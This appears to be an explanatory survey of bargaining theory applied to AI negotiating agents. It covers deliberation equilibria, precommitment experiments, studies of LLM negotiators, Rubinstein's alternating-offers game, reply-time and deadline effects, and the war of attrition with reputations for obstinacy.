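To decide where to spend its time, an agent uses a *performance profile*, a statistical record of how the value of a plan improved with computing time in earlier runs. Larson and Sandholm arrange this record as a tree. A plan worth 8 after one step might have a 70% chance of reaching 10 after the next and a 30% chance of staying at 8. The agent considers only the branches that follow from its current point in the tree, so it revises its forecast when a run starts badly.

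*Designing Auctions for Deliberative Agents*, by Larson and Sandholm, applies the term *deliberation equilibrium* to games of this kind. In such an equilibrium, neither agent can gain by changing what it computes or how it bargains, given what the other does. In the simplest case, an agent knows it will receive the offer. Larson and Sandholm proved that this agent should work only on its own plan, whatever the other agent does, and accept any offer at least as good as that plan. If the companies do pool, nobody will use the plan, and its only purpose was to raise the minimum offer the receiver would accept.

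The agent making the offer has a harder choice. Suppose first that both performance profiles are certain. By the deadline, company B's own plan will be worth 40. If company A spends all its time on one plan, it could have either its own plan worth 50 or a joint plan worth 120. With the joint plan, A can offer B 40 and keep 80, so it should work only on the joint plan. If the joint plan would reach only 85, A would keep 45 after paying B, so it should work only on its own plan and not pool. Splitting its time doesn't help in either case, because A's own plan is useless if the companies pool, since B can't make a counteroffer, and the joint plan is useless if they don't.

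When the profiles are uncertain, A may also want to work on B's problem to find out how much B will accept. In the earlier 20-or-60 problem, B's own plan will be worth 20 or 60 with equal probability. Suppose A can reach a joint plan worth 100 and has nothing to fall back on. If A makes an offer without knowing what B's plan is worth, it can expect to get 40. If A spends some of its time finding out, the joint plan will be worse, but A can give B just what B's plan is worth, which is 40 on average, and keep the rest. Finding out is therefore worthwhile as long as the joint plan is still worth more than 80.

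If the agents know when the deadline is, they can plan backwards from it. Larson and Sandholm give an algorithm for this, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the agents know only the odds of each possible deadline, A has to weigh, at every step, the best offer it could make if time ran out now against what it would gain by continuing. The risk of running out of time also grows as they continue. If the deadline is equally likely to fall on any of ten steps and hasn't come yet, the chance that it falls on the current step is 10% at the first step, 20% at the sixth and 50% at the ninth.

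Larson and Sandholm showed that when neither agent knows which of them will make the offer, some games have no equilibrium unless the agents randomise over what to compute.

Two years later, Larson and Sandholm, in *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents*, let the agents take turns making offers while they compute. They proved that when the profiles are uncertain and keep improving until the deadline, no agent makes an offer before then, because early offers give away information. The outcome is the same as with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, even though each agent has far more options. Suppose B offers A 70 out of a joint plan that A knows to be worth 110. B would not propose a deal worse than its own plan, so A learns that B's plan is worth no more than 40 and can hold out for a better deal. If A makes an early offer and B accepts it, A has probably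 offered too much.

The agents may also have different deadlines. They must agree by the earlier one, and if they don't, the agent with more time can keep improving its own plan. Having the later deadline doesn't always make an agent stronger, because it also matters who makes the offer at the earlier deadline. If the deadlines are private, both agents again wait until the earlier one before making any offer.

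This argument for waiting depends heavily on its assumptions, so it doesn't apply generally. Computing carries no penalty before the deadline and the surplus doesn't shrink, so the agents never have to decide when to stop. They also know each other's performance profiles, an assumption Larson and Sandholm defend by arguing that firms solving similar problems for years will end up with similar algorithms. Most importantly for a negotiator worried about being too slow, neither agent can make a binding demand before the deadline. If one could, the other might lose the deal by waiting. The advice on where to direct the thinking probably does carry over. An agent that expects to receive a final offer should improve its alternatives, while one that expects to make the offer should work out how much there is to share and what the other side will accept.

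### Precommitting before the other side's costs are known

In *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, Konrad and Thum (2014) studied a country that promises to cut its emissions whatever the other country does, and then tries to negotiate without knowing the other's costs. Such a promise is a concession, unlike a binding demand. They found that it makes agreement less likely, although the European Union has seemed to regard such promises as a good example that others will follow.

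In *To Commit or not to Commit?*, Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014) turned the model into a laboratory game. A cut by either country is worth 10 to the other and has a net cost of between 0 and 10 to the country that makes it. Only that country knows its cost. Neither would cut alone, but their combined payoff rises if both cut. Country A proposes a payment to or from country B, and B accepts or rejects the proposal.

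Suppose A's cost is 4. Without a precommitment, A's best offer is that both cut and B pays A 2. B accepts if its own cost is below 8, which is 80% likely if costs are spread evenly. If A has already promised to cut, B gets the 10 whether or not it agrees, so A has to pay B to cut as well. A's best offer is now to pay B 5, and B accepts only if its cost is below 5, which is 50% likely. Averaged over all of A's possible costs, the chance of agreement falls from 75% to 50%. The promise reduces the surplus left to gain from agreeing, so A loses less if the talks fail and bargains harder.

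Less agreement doesn't necessarily reduce the total gain. With these numbers, the two countries together gain 8.75 on average either way, because A's cut happens even when the talks fail. But A's average payoff drops from about 5.8 to −2.5, and B gains the difference. A supplier's agent makes the same mistake if it promises faster delivery before discussing the price, because it gives away something it could have sold.

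Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction on 360 people in Magdeburg, Germany, imposing the precommitment on some of the A players. They ran three versions of the game:

| Version | Agreement without precommitment | Agreement with precommitment |
|---|---|---|
| No cuts beyond any precommitment if B rejects | 72% | 36% |
| Players free to cut or not after a rejection | 55% | 47% |
| The same freedom, plus three minutes of chat beforehand | 91% | 73% |

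The middle gap is not statistically significant, so the effect is weaker than the first row suggests. The gap shrank mainly because more B players without a precommitted partner rejected offers worth more to them than the expected payoff from refusing. Hoffmann and colleagues think some of them hoped A would cut anyway and they would benefit for free.

Resentment may also partly explain the large gap in the first version. Precommitted A players offered an average of 0.77 instead of the predicted 5, and only 38 of their 150 offers would have left B better off. They may have felt that they had already given enough. B players sometimes made up for this by accepting at a loss, especially after a chat, when B players with a precommitted partner took a loss in 39 of their 109 acceptances. An AI agent might show neither tendency, and the basic model could then be a better guide to its behaviour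 than the experiment.

Each person played five games, but the statistical tests treat every game as independent, which probably makes the significant differences look more certain than they are. Also, nobody chose to precommit, and B players might reward a voluntary promise more generously.

In the Jena experiment, by contrast, binding minimums made agreement more likely, perhaps because proposers could see which offers would fail. In Magdeburg, B learned nothing about A's cost from the precommitment, and A still had to guess B's. An early commitment seems much more likely to help the parties agree if it resolves an uncertainty than if it only reduces what is left to negotiate.

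### What thinking buys current models

The 20-or-60 calculation assumes that an agent that learns the seller's cost will act on it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents do. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each had private weights for the terms. In some conditions, an agent also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The study ran 100 negotiations per condition and scored each side from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal).

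| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.069 is probably not due to chance. The seller should have gained from the extra information, but there is no sign that it did. It lost 0.044, which is small enough to be chance.

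The agents had understood the information. Cosentino and colleagues used another LLM to extract beliefs from the models' written reasoning, and by the middle of the negotiation more than 70% of informed buyers' statements about the seller's priorities were correct. But sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting much in return. When sellers gave up their preferred car model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of what it was when buyers gave up theirs. The first price anyone mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much either side cared about price did.

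Cosentino and colleagues tested one remedy, which was to make the agent name a concession and a demand before every offer. With both sides informed, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. The agents could describe a sensible trade but didn't fit it into a plan that lasted several turns.

This can wipe out the value of thinking. Suppose the buyer's agent learns the seller's cost and then, out of the same accommodating habit, pays 20 more than the seller needs. It gains 60 from the low-cost seller and 20 from the high-cost one, an average of 40. It could have gained as much by binding itself without learning anything, with no risk of losing its chance to do so. Qwen3 is a 2025 model, and stronger ones may do better. But more reasoning doesn't automatically fix the problem. Liang and Xu found that raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort sped up its deals without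 changing how the surplus was divided.

Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, removed the opponent to see where value is lost. They gave six small open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, a private value for an item and a menu of five or seven possible bids, each with an estimated chance of winning. The best bid has the highest expected profit, which is the chance of winning times the profit from winning. If the item is worth 100, a bid of 50 that wins 60% of the time earns 30 on average, while a bid of 80 that wins 90% of the time earns 18. A calculator can solve this exactly, so any shortfall comes from the model or from how its operator runs it.

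The researchers built 216 such menus from eBay closing prices and controlled how many tokens (word fragments) each model could write before answering. Allowing up to 256 tokens barely improved the results. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, earned 77.5% of the best possible profit with no reasoning, 75.8% with 256 tokens, 83.6% with 512 and 95.0% with 768. An agent that looked one step ahead and judged further thinking by the results of the first 256 tokens would have stopped just before more thinking began to raise its profit.

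At 768 tokens of reasoning, the six models had closed between 42% and 85% of the gap between their performance without reasoning and the calculator's. When five of them could choose when to stop, up to 4,096 tokens, they closed between 91% and 100% of it. The 768 tokens cost less than one cent, while even the least valuable menu offered an expected profit of $1.75. A tight limit on reasoning therefore lost more profit than it saved in tokens, though a bargaining agent with an impatient opponent would also have to consider what it could lose by delaying.

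Budget was only part of the problem. The models often wrote down the value of the best bid, ranked it first by their own numbers and then chose another. Arithmetic errors explained at most 5% of the loss for five of the six models. In four models, between 40% and 48% of the wrong answers were the highest bid on the menu, compared with about 18% if wrong options were picked at random. Khaleti and colleagues shuffled the menus, so option order doesn't explain this. The models seem to favor the bid most likely to win, at the expense of profit. A similar preference in bargaining would lead an agent to overpay to secure a deal, but the study didn't test that.

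Some of the loss came from how the researchers asked for the answer. The weakest model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, recovered 42% of the lead when they requested its choice while its reasoning section was still open, and 84% when they closed the section first. They also tested an automatic check that compares the model's choice with the values in its own reasoning. Replacing the bids that failed this check with the calculator's bids raised recovery at 768 tokens from 42–85% to 84–100%. Real negotiators rarely have a calculator that can find the right answer, but a designer can still use a failed check to flag a commitment for review before the agent makes it.

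Models also have trouble deciding when to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents using search tools often judge a source to be useless and then query it again. When small models were told they had only eight actions, they stopped at the eighth, whatever they had found by then. When the researchers doubled the limit to 16, the agents answered at the sixteenth action and roughly doubled their queries to the failing source, with no more success. An agent like this would use all the thinking time its designer allowed, even if the first minute had settled the question. Models don't seem to pay much attention to stakes either. According to *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026), Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models respond only weakly to the points on offer when they divide a fixed token budget between problems.

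A designer can directly measure part of the value of more thinking by cutting off an agent's reasoning at different points and checking whether its action changes. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a separate stopping rule on such comparisons, rewarding it for stopping early when the action would match the one from full reasoning. For a negotiator, this would identify thinking that no longer affects its actions. It would not detect the informed seller's mistake in the car negotiation, because the seller's full reasoning led to the poor offer.

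## Working out what slow thinking costs in bargaining power

Thinking longer before each reply delays the deal. It may also reduce the negotiator's share, because an opponent that answers faster loses less by refusing an offer. The usual starting point for estimating this reduction is a bargaining game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, in which each side's share depends on how much both sides lose by waiting.

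### Taking turns to make offers

Two sides, A and B, are dividing 100. A proposes a split. B either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counteroffer one round later. They keep alternating in this way, with no limit on the number of rounds, until one accepts. Neither side can make a binding demand. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) justify this assumption in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* on the grounds that they share Schelling's doubts about how often parties can really commit themselves. A threat to refuse is therefore credible only if the party would want to carry it out when the time came.

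Suppose both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. B will refuse any offer worth less to it than waiting a round and proposing a split itself, and A has no reason to offer more. The same holds with the roles reversed. The only split that satisfies both conditions gives the proposer 52.6 and the responder 47.4, which is 90% of 52.6. The responder accepts at once, so the threat of delay determines the split even though no delay occurs.

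If the two discount factors are d_A and d_B, the share that A keeps as proposer, which *Information Bargaining* (2025) also gives, is

(1 − d_B) / (1 − d_A × d_B).

If B's discount factor falls to 0.8 while A's stays at 0.9, A keeps 71.4. In this game, being more patient always increases a player's share. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of a house worth £50,000 to its owner and £70,000 to a buyer. If the two are equally impatient, they will probably agree on £60,000, but a buyer who is desperate for a home might pay £69,000 to a seller in no hurry. A party can also prepare so that waiting does it less harm. Britain's Coal Board, for example, stockpiled a year's worth of coal before it took on the miners' union.

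A computing bill works differently, because it stays the same however large the surplus is. Suppose A and B are dividing a surplus of 100 that doesn't shrink, and each round costs A 1 and B 2. If A proposes first, it takes all 100. If B proposes first, B keeps only 1, because A could refuse and collect 100 a round later at a cost of 1. The size of the gap between their costs hardly matters, so an agent that pays 2 cents a round would do almost as badly against one that pays 1.9. A real negotiator is unlikely to surrender everything over a tenth of a cent, and the same doubt applies to the next result.

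### When one side takes longer to answer

So far every round has lasted equally long for both sides. Muthoo (1999), in *Procedures*, a textbook chapter on the rules of bargaining, stresses that who makes offers and when can have a large effect on the outcome. Suppose, then, that either side can accept an offer instantly, but after refusing one A needs T_A seconds to make a counteroffer and B needs T_B. If time erodes side i's payoff at a rate r_i per second, its discount factor is

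d_i = exp(−r_i × T_i).

The formula for A's share is the same as before, but uses these discount factors. Each side's own reply time weakens its position, because when it considers refusing, it compares the current offer with the one it could make once it is ready.

If payoffs shrink by about 1% a second for both sides, and A needs 10 seconds to reply while B needs 1, then A gets 9.6% of the total if it proposes first and 8.6% if B does. B can offer A very little because A loses almost a tenth of the payoff it hopes for each time it refuses, while B loses only about 1%.

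As both reply times shrink towards zero, it stops mattering who goes first, and A's share tends to

r_B T_B / (r_A T_A + r_B T_B).

With equal rates and reply times of 10 seconds and 1 second, the slower side gets 1/11, or about 9%. Its share would be the same at 10 milliseconds and 1 millisecond, since only the ratio matters. The table shows A's share against an opponent that always takes 10 seconds.

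| A's reply time | A's share of 100 |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 67 |
| 10 seconds | 50 |
| 20 seconds | 33 |
| 40 seconds | 20 |
| 100 seconds | 9 |

An agent that doubles its reply time from 10 seconds to 20 therefore gives up 17. If the model is right, the extra thinking has to gain the agent at least that much in some other way, for instance by finding a better alternative.

An agent loses much less bargaining power from one long think than from being slow every time, provided the other side expects it to be quick afterwards. In the example with payoffs shrinking by 1% a second, if A needs 10 seconds for every reply, it gets 8.6 when B opens. If A needs 10 seconds for its first reply but only 1 second for each later one, and B knows this, A gets about 45.

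The agent can also do its thinking before the bargaining starts. In Rubinstein's game, the best counteroffer doesn't depend on the offer the agent has just refused, so the agent can work it out in advance. Preparing this way is less useful when the other side's offers reveal information about its costs, because the agent then has something new to think about after each offer.

A good alternative also limits how much a slow agent loses. Binmore and colleagues describe bargaining in which a party can refuse an offer and take another deal instead. The alternative affects the outcome only if it is worth more than the party would get by bargaining, and then the party gets exactly what the alternative is worth. A second supplier worth 30 to the buyer's agent doesn't help if the agent would get 50 anyway, but it raises what a slow agent gets from 9 to 30.

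This rule holds when a party has to hear an offer before it can leave. Binmore and colleagues report a result by Shaked for markets where parties make binding deals quickly by telephone and can hang up as soon as the other side refuses. Such markets have several equilibria, and a threat that an offer is final works in only some of them. Software that can close a session at any moment looks more like the telephone market.

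### How far to trust the 9%

In most ordinary trade, the 9% figure is hard to believe. At an interest rate of 10% a year, waiting 10 seconds for $100 costs about three millionths of a dollar. Yet in the model, A gives up $41 because its opponent can impose losses that small on A at less cost to itself than A would bear to impose them in return.

The argument works only if the two sides can haggle over amounts that small. Binmore and colleagues point out that if the parties must divide a dollar into whole cents, and each side's payoff loses less than 1% of its value per round, any division can be an equilibrium. A party that expects 40 cents will refuse 39, because waiting a round to get 40 costs it less than a cent. With $100 to divide into whole cents and interest at 10% a year, a reply must take almost nine hours to cost either side a cent. When both sides reply much faster than that, the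 theory doesn't predict a particular split, and a difference between 10 seconds and 1 second gives B no particular claim to a larger share.

Reply times matter more when the deal can disappear, either because another buyer takes the item or because the seller's agent moves on to its next customer. Binmore and colleagues model this by assuming that each refusal carries some chance of ending the talks. The chance that the talks continue then serves as the discount factor. If there is a 1% chance each second that the deal disappears and leaves both sides with nothing, the earlier example applies unchanged and the slow agent again gets about 9. A designer should therefore find out how quickly deals disappear in a given market before paying for faster replies.

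The model also treats reply time as outside the agent's control. As Binmore and colleagues note, a party that has just refused an offer would rather reply immediately if it could. Perry and Reny, in *A Non-cooperative Bargaining Model with Strategically Timed Offers*, let the parties make offers whenever they like, except that each must wait a fixed time between its own offers. If both can react arbitrarily fast to each other, the outcomes resemble Rubinstein's and are efficient. An agent slowed by its AI model has a handicap that these fast parties lack, apart from anything its delays may reveal.

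A marketplace operator can remove the slower agent's handicap by passing on offers only in fixed slots. If the slots are a minute apart, A's reply time of 10 seconds and B's of 1 second both become 60 seconds, and the agents split the surplus almost evenly. The gap between slots must be long enough for the slower agent to reply. If the slots are 5 seconds apart, A misses the first one after each refusal and replies in 10 seconds while B replies in 5, so A gets a third of the surplus.

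### Deadlines

Rubinstein's game has no last round, but many negotiations have one. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, studied agents that each have a firm deadline unknown to the other and can make and accept offers at any moment. They proved that in the only equilibrium outcome, both agents wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent facing it concedes everything.

Neither agent would settle for an even split an hour earlier, because early offers give away information, as they do in Larson and Sandholm's game. An agent would accept 50 only if it doubted that it could outlast the other, so proposing 50 is a sign of an early deadline, and the other agent should hold out for more.

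The same reasoning eliminates every compromise. Agents with very late deadlines won't take 50, because they expect to win. Among the agents that might still take it, the one with the latest deadline knows it can outlast the others, so it should refuse too. Then the agent with the next latest deadline should refuse, and so on until no agent is left that would take 50.

Suppose the buyer's agent has to finish by five o'clock and the seller's agent by six. At five, the buyer's agent can concede or get nothing, so the seller takes the 100. Keeping the deadline secret doesn't help the buyer, because its deadline still arrives first. Sandholm and Vulkan found that in most cases an agent's discount factor makes no difference to its payoff.

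Operators often set deadlines for reasons unrelated to bargaining. If a designer ends every session after 10 minutes to save on computing, the agent has a firm deadline, and in this model it loses everything to an opponent whose sessions last 20 minutes. Real outcomes are likely to be milder, because many deadlines are flexible and a person offered nothing at the deadline may well walk away out of spite.

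Slow thinking loses an agent little bargaining power while both agents are waiting anyway, but it can lose a great deal in the final seconds before a shared deadline that both know. If one agent replies in 1 second and the other needs 10 seconds to prepare a counteroffer, the fast agent can make its last offer 5 seconds before the deadline, and the slow agent can only accept or refuse. That makes the offer an ultimatum, even though the fast agent hasn't committed itself to anything, and a slow agent that cares only about money should accept almost any terms.

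### A bargainer that loses track of the rounds

The ultimatum works because the slow agent knows that time has run out. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2026) shows that an agent can gain by not knowing this. In the model, one side makes all the offers and the other only accepts or refuses. They have a fixed number of rounds to agree on one of two deals, one that suits the proposer and one that suits the responder. If they haven't agreed by the end of the last round, both get nothing.

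Suppose the proposer can offer either 80 for itself and 20 for the responder, or the reverse, and there are two rounds with no discounting. A responder that counts rounds will accept 20 in the second, so the proposer can insist on 80 in both rounds and get it. An absentminded responder can't tell which round it is in, so it has to treat an offer of 20 the same way each time. It can reasonably refuse 20 even in the last round, because as far as it knows, a better offer might still be coming.

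Wittbrodt finds three equilibria when the players are patient enough. In the first, the responder always accepts 20, as it would if it could count. In the second, the proposer expects a refusal and offers 80 from the start. The third involves some bluffing. With these numbers, the responder accepts an offer of 20 a quarter of the time. The proposer offers 20 in the first round and raises its offer to 80 in the second a third of the time. The talks fail 37.5% of the time. The responder averages 27.5, up from 20, while the proposer's average drops from 80 to 35.

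Wittbrodt uses absentmindedness to stand for any rule that ignores how many chances remain, such as a mandate specifying which proposals a bargaining committee may accept. In equilibrium, the absentminded side behaves exactly like a bargainer that has precommitted to accepting a given offer with the same probability in every round. An LLM agent would come close to this kind of absentmindedness if its operator started it afresh for each offer, with no clock and no count of the rounds.

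Like any precommitment, this one works only if the other side understands it. If the proposer wrongly assumes the agent can count and offers 20 in both rounds, the agent accepts 44% of the time and averages less than 9, which is worse than taking the 20.

The advantage is also weaker when the parties can adjust a price instead of choosing between two fixed deals. With an adjustable price, impatient players whose strategies ignore past offers agree immediately. Delay occurs only if players are patient and can respond to what happened earlier. For a purchasing agent that haggles over price, hiding the clock looks like an unreliable way to gain 7.5, especially since it can destroy more than a third of the surplus.

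### What delay cost nine LLMs

Liang and Xu tested LLM agents in a game much like Rubinstein's, using nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller can make a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Both agents' prompts included both sides' discount factors, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 a round.

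In the theoretical equilibrium, the two sides settle in the first round if the buyer opens and by the second if the seller opens, which gives the benchmark of 1.25 rounds. The LLMs took more than twice as long. The delay used up 21% of the surplus when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, and 34% when the buyer's was only 0.4.

Sellers seem to have caused some of the delay by guessing when they could have calculated. When they opened, they proposed an average of 60.5 units, about halfway between the two levels of demand, which suits neither kind of buyer. Buyers, who knew the demand, opened with about 78 or 42 units, which is close to ideal.

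Three of the models show how much speed could matter. Each played against a copy of itself.

| Model | Average rounds | Surplus captured before discounting | Surplus captured after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.45 | 98.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.75 | 98.7% | 50.8% |

The three models agreed on contracts of almost equal quality, but Qwen3-Max took more than one round longer and lost half the surplus. The extra rounds may not explain the whole gap, because Qwen3-Max's buyers got 91% of the surplus. In two of the four settings the buyer was the less patient side, so any delay there shrank the larger share faster.

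Some agents used delay to get better terms. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, agreement took 2.46 rounds and the seller kept 65% of the surplus. With the roles reversed, agreement took 2.03 rounds and GPT-5-mini kept 48% as the seller. Liang and Xu interpret this as a sign that the stronger model was more willing to hold out.

A round between two LLMs takes seconds, and few owners lose 10% of a deal's value in that time. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test. The losses become realistic if each round waits for a manager's approval, or if another customer could take the goods.

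When Liang and Xu removed every mention of discounting from the prompts of agents with discount factors of 0.9, bargaining lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02. In both cases, the agents captured about 95% of the surplus before discounting. Telling agents that time matters speeds them up, but they still take much longer to agree than theory predicts.

### Telling an agent how patient to be

In their main analysis, Liang and Xu varied patience, the model's capability, who opened and the level of demand. Patience had the largest effect on the split, accounting for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that the four factors explained. But together the four explained only 15% of all the variation, so a designer who sets an agent's patience still leaves most of the result to other factors.

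The effect runs in the direction Rubinstein's game predicts. When buyers had a discount factor of 0.9 and sellers had 0.4, buyers got 71% of the surplus. When the factors were reversed, buyers got 40%. The equilibrium shares are about 91% and 13%, so the LLMs split the surplus much more evenly than the theory predicts.

The buyer's share also varied with the company that made the model. When copies of the same model faced each other, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. These averages don't predict the results when different models face each other. Gemini-3-Pro, which split the surplus fairly evenly with its own copy, took 67% as a buyer against the top OpenAI and Alibaba models. It reasoned openly about who was more patient and typically opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus.

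In Rubinstein's game, a party's discount factor reflects what delay costs it. An owner who sends an LLM to bargain can put any discount factor in the prompt, regardless of the real cost of delay, which depends on things like slow servers and approval procedures. Liang and Xu tested prompts with discount factors of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 against an opponent at 0.9, and calculated which would have earned the most for owners with different real costs.

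| Owner's real discount factor | Role | Prompted discount factor that earned most on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Seller | 0.9 for all nine models |
| 0.9 | Buyer | 0.9 for four models, a lower one for five |
| 0.7 | Seller | 0.9 for seven models, 0.7 for two |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 0.7 for four models, 0.9 for three, 0.4 for two |

For sellers, prompting for 0.9 was best in almost every case, which means overstating the owner's patience when the owner loses a fair amount from delay. Since 0.9 was the highest value tested, an even more patient prompt might have done better.

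Buyers are harder to advise because understating patience helped some of them considerably. In a game where the surplus averages about 1,560, GPT-4o-mini earned 278 more when prompted with a patience of 0.7 instead of the owner's true 0.9, and GPT-5-mini earned 234 more. A buyer told to hurry may agree sooner and lose less to discounting, though Liang and Xu did not isolate the cause. Who makes the first offer probably also matters, because understating patience helped when the seller went first.

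These gains are likely to be smaller in practice. Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, and each model's average at each setting came from only 60 negotiations, so some of the best settings probably came out ahead by chance. More importantly, they told each side in its prompt how patient the other was. An owner can't normally do that, and an opponent free to doubt a claim of patience may ignore it. The study doesn't show whether a private instruction to be patient would work as well.

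A separate test looked at thinking time directly. Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 against itself 720 times, with low, medium or high reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Average rounds | Surplus captured after discounting | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 78.5% | 36.5% |

More reasoning effort shortened the bargaining, mostly in the step from low to medium. The differences in the buyer's share were small enough to be chance. Every negotiation ended in a deal, and effort had no clear effect on the quality of the contracts. Having no reasoning at all may be more dangerous than low effort, since nearly all the loss-making deals in the main experiment came from the two models without built-in reasoning, although they were also the oldest.

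The effort test can't show whether an agent that thinks harder than its opponent gets a better split, because both sides always had the same effort setting. Liang and Xu also measured delay in rounds, not seconds. Going from low to high effort cut the number of rounds by 14%, but the whole negotiation still takes more time if each high-effort round takes more than about 17% longer. If the deal loses value every second, high effort could then leave both sides with less, despite taking fewer rounds.

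## Deciding how long to hold out when neither side gives way

When two agents' demands clash and either can still back down, each can wait and hope that the other does so first. Economists call this a *war of attrition*. Unlike in the earlier one-shot models, the agents don't have to settle the matter in one move. Waiting hurts both sides, and the first to give way gets the smaller share.

### The rate at which each side gives way

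Suppose the buyer's and seller's agents have each demanded 60 of 100. Whoever gives way gets 40 and the other gets 60. Every payoff shrinks by 5% a round.

The seller's agent can give way now or hold out for another round. Holding out costs it 5% of 40, which is 2. If the buyer's agent gives way during that round, the seller's side gains an extra 20, so holding out is worthwhile if the chance of that is more than 10%.

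If the seller's agent knew that the buyer's agent would never give way, it would give way itself at once. If it knew that the buyer's agent was about to, it would wait. A stand-off lasts only if neither can predict the other, so each gives way at random, at exactly the rate that leaves the other indifferent. With a discount rate of r, the rate λ satisfies 40r = 20λ, so λ is 2r, or 10% a round here. If the two sides demand a and b out of 100, the side demanding a gives way at the rate

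λ_a = r_b × (100 − a) / (a + b − 100),

where r_b is the other side's discount rate.

If each side gives way at a rate of 10% a round, the combined rate is 20%, and agreement takes five rounds on average. Each side is equally likely to win, so without delay each would average 50. The delay reduces that by a fifth to 40, which either side could have had by giving way at the start, so on average neither gains anything by holding out. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (2022) gives a similar result for identical firms deciding when to leave a shrinking market. Each firm gets only what it would get against an opponent that never leaves.

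Larger demands make the wait much longer. If both sides demand 80, each has a less than 2% chance of giving way in any round, agreement takes 30 rounds on average, and each side's expected payoff is 20.

There are reasons to doubt this as a prediction. The formula makes an agent's rate of giving way depend on the other side's patience and not its own, so becoming more patient doesn't raise a side's expected payoff. The game also has other equilibria, including one where the buyer's agent gives way immediately because it expects the seller's agent never to, and one where the roles are reversed. *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2022) shows that gradual giving way can stop being an equilibrium when payoffs fluctuate randomly and the two sides differ. Even when both sides have private information, the game generally has a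 continuum of equilibria, according to *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026).

### A small chance that the other side will never give way

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, got a single answer by assuming that each side has some chance of being obstinate, meaning that it always demands the same share and never accepts less. An AI agent with a hard floor in its code fits this description. A flexible agent can pretend to be obstinate, and in equilibrium it does so until it gives way. Neither side offers a compromise, because doing so would reveal that it is flexible and give its opponent a strong reason to hold out. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, says that revealing flexibility is "basically" admitting defeat.

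An agent's reputation for obstinacy grows the longer it holds out, because only flexible agents give way. Suppose each side in the example has a 10% chance of being obstinate. After seven rounds without a deal, that chance has risen to 20%. After 16 rounds it is 50%, and after 23 rounds each side is certain that the other will never give way. The talks fail for good only if both sides are obstinate, which happens 1% of the time.

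Both reputations have to reach certainty at the same moment. Suppose the buyer's side would reach it first. A flexible seller's agent would then give way at that moment, since it would have nothing left to wait for. But a flexible buyer's agent would anticipate this and stop giving way shortly beforehand, so the seller's agent would no longer have a reason to wait. To prevent this, the side whose reputation would take longer to build must give way immediately with some probability. If it holds out instead, its reputation jumps, and the two then reach certainty together.

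A side's reputation for obstinacy takes ln(1/z)/λ rounds to reach certainty, where z is its initial chance of being obstinate and λ is the rate at which it gives way. The side that takes longer is the weaker one. The table starts with two sides that each demand 60, lose 5% a round and have a 10% chance of being obstinate, then changes one thing at a time. The payoffs are for flexible agents.

| What changes | Chance that the seller's side gives way at once | Buyer's side expects | Seller's side expects |
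|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 40 | 40 |
| Seller's side is only 5% likely to be obstinate | 50% | 50 | 40 |
| Seller's side loses 10% a round | 68% | 54 | 40 |
| Seller's side demands 80 | 68% | 47 | 40 |

The last row shows that asking for more weakens the seller's side. The buyer then has less to gain by giving way, so the seller's agent builds its reputation more slowly.

A side can make up for being less patient with a stronger reputation for obstinacy. If the buyer's side loses 5% a round and has a 10% chance of being obstinate, a seller's side that loses 10% a round would need a 32% chance of being obstinate to match it.

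When the two sides make equal demands and are equally patient, only the ratio of their reputations for obstinacy matters. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) gives the weaker side's chance of giving way at once as 1 minus the ratio of its reputation to the stronger side's. A side with a 0.1% chance of being obstinate is therefore as badly off against one with 0.2% as a side with 5% is against one with 10%. Real negotiators probably wouldn't respond to a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, and probably couldn't measure it.

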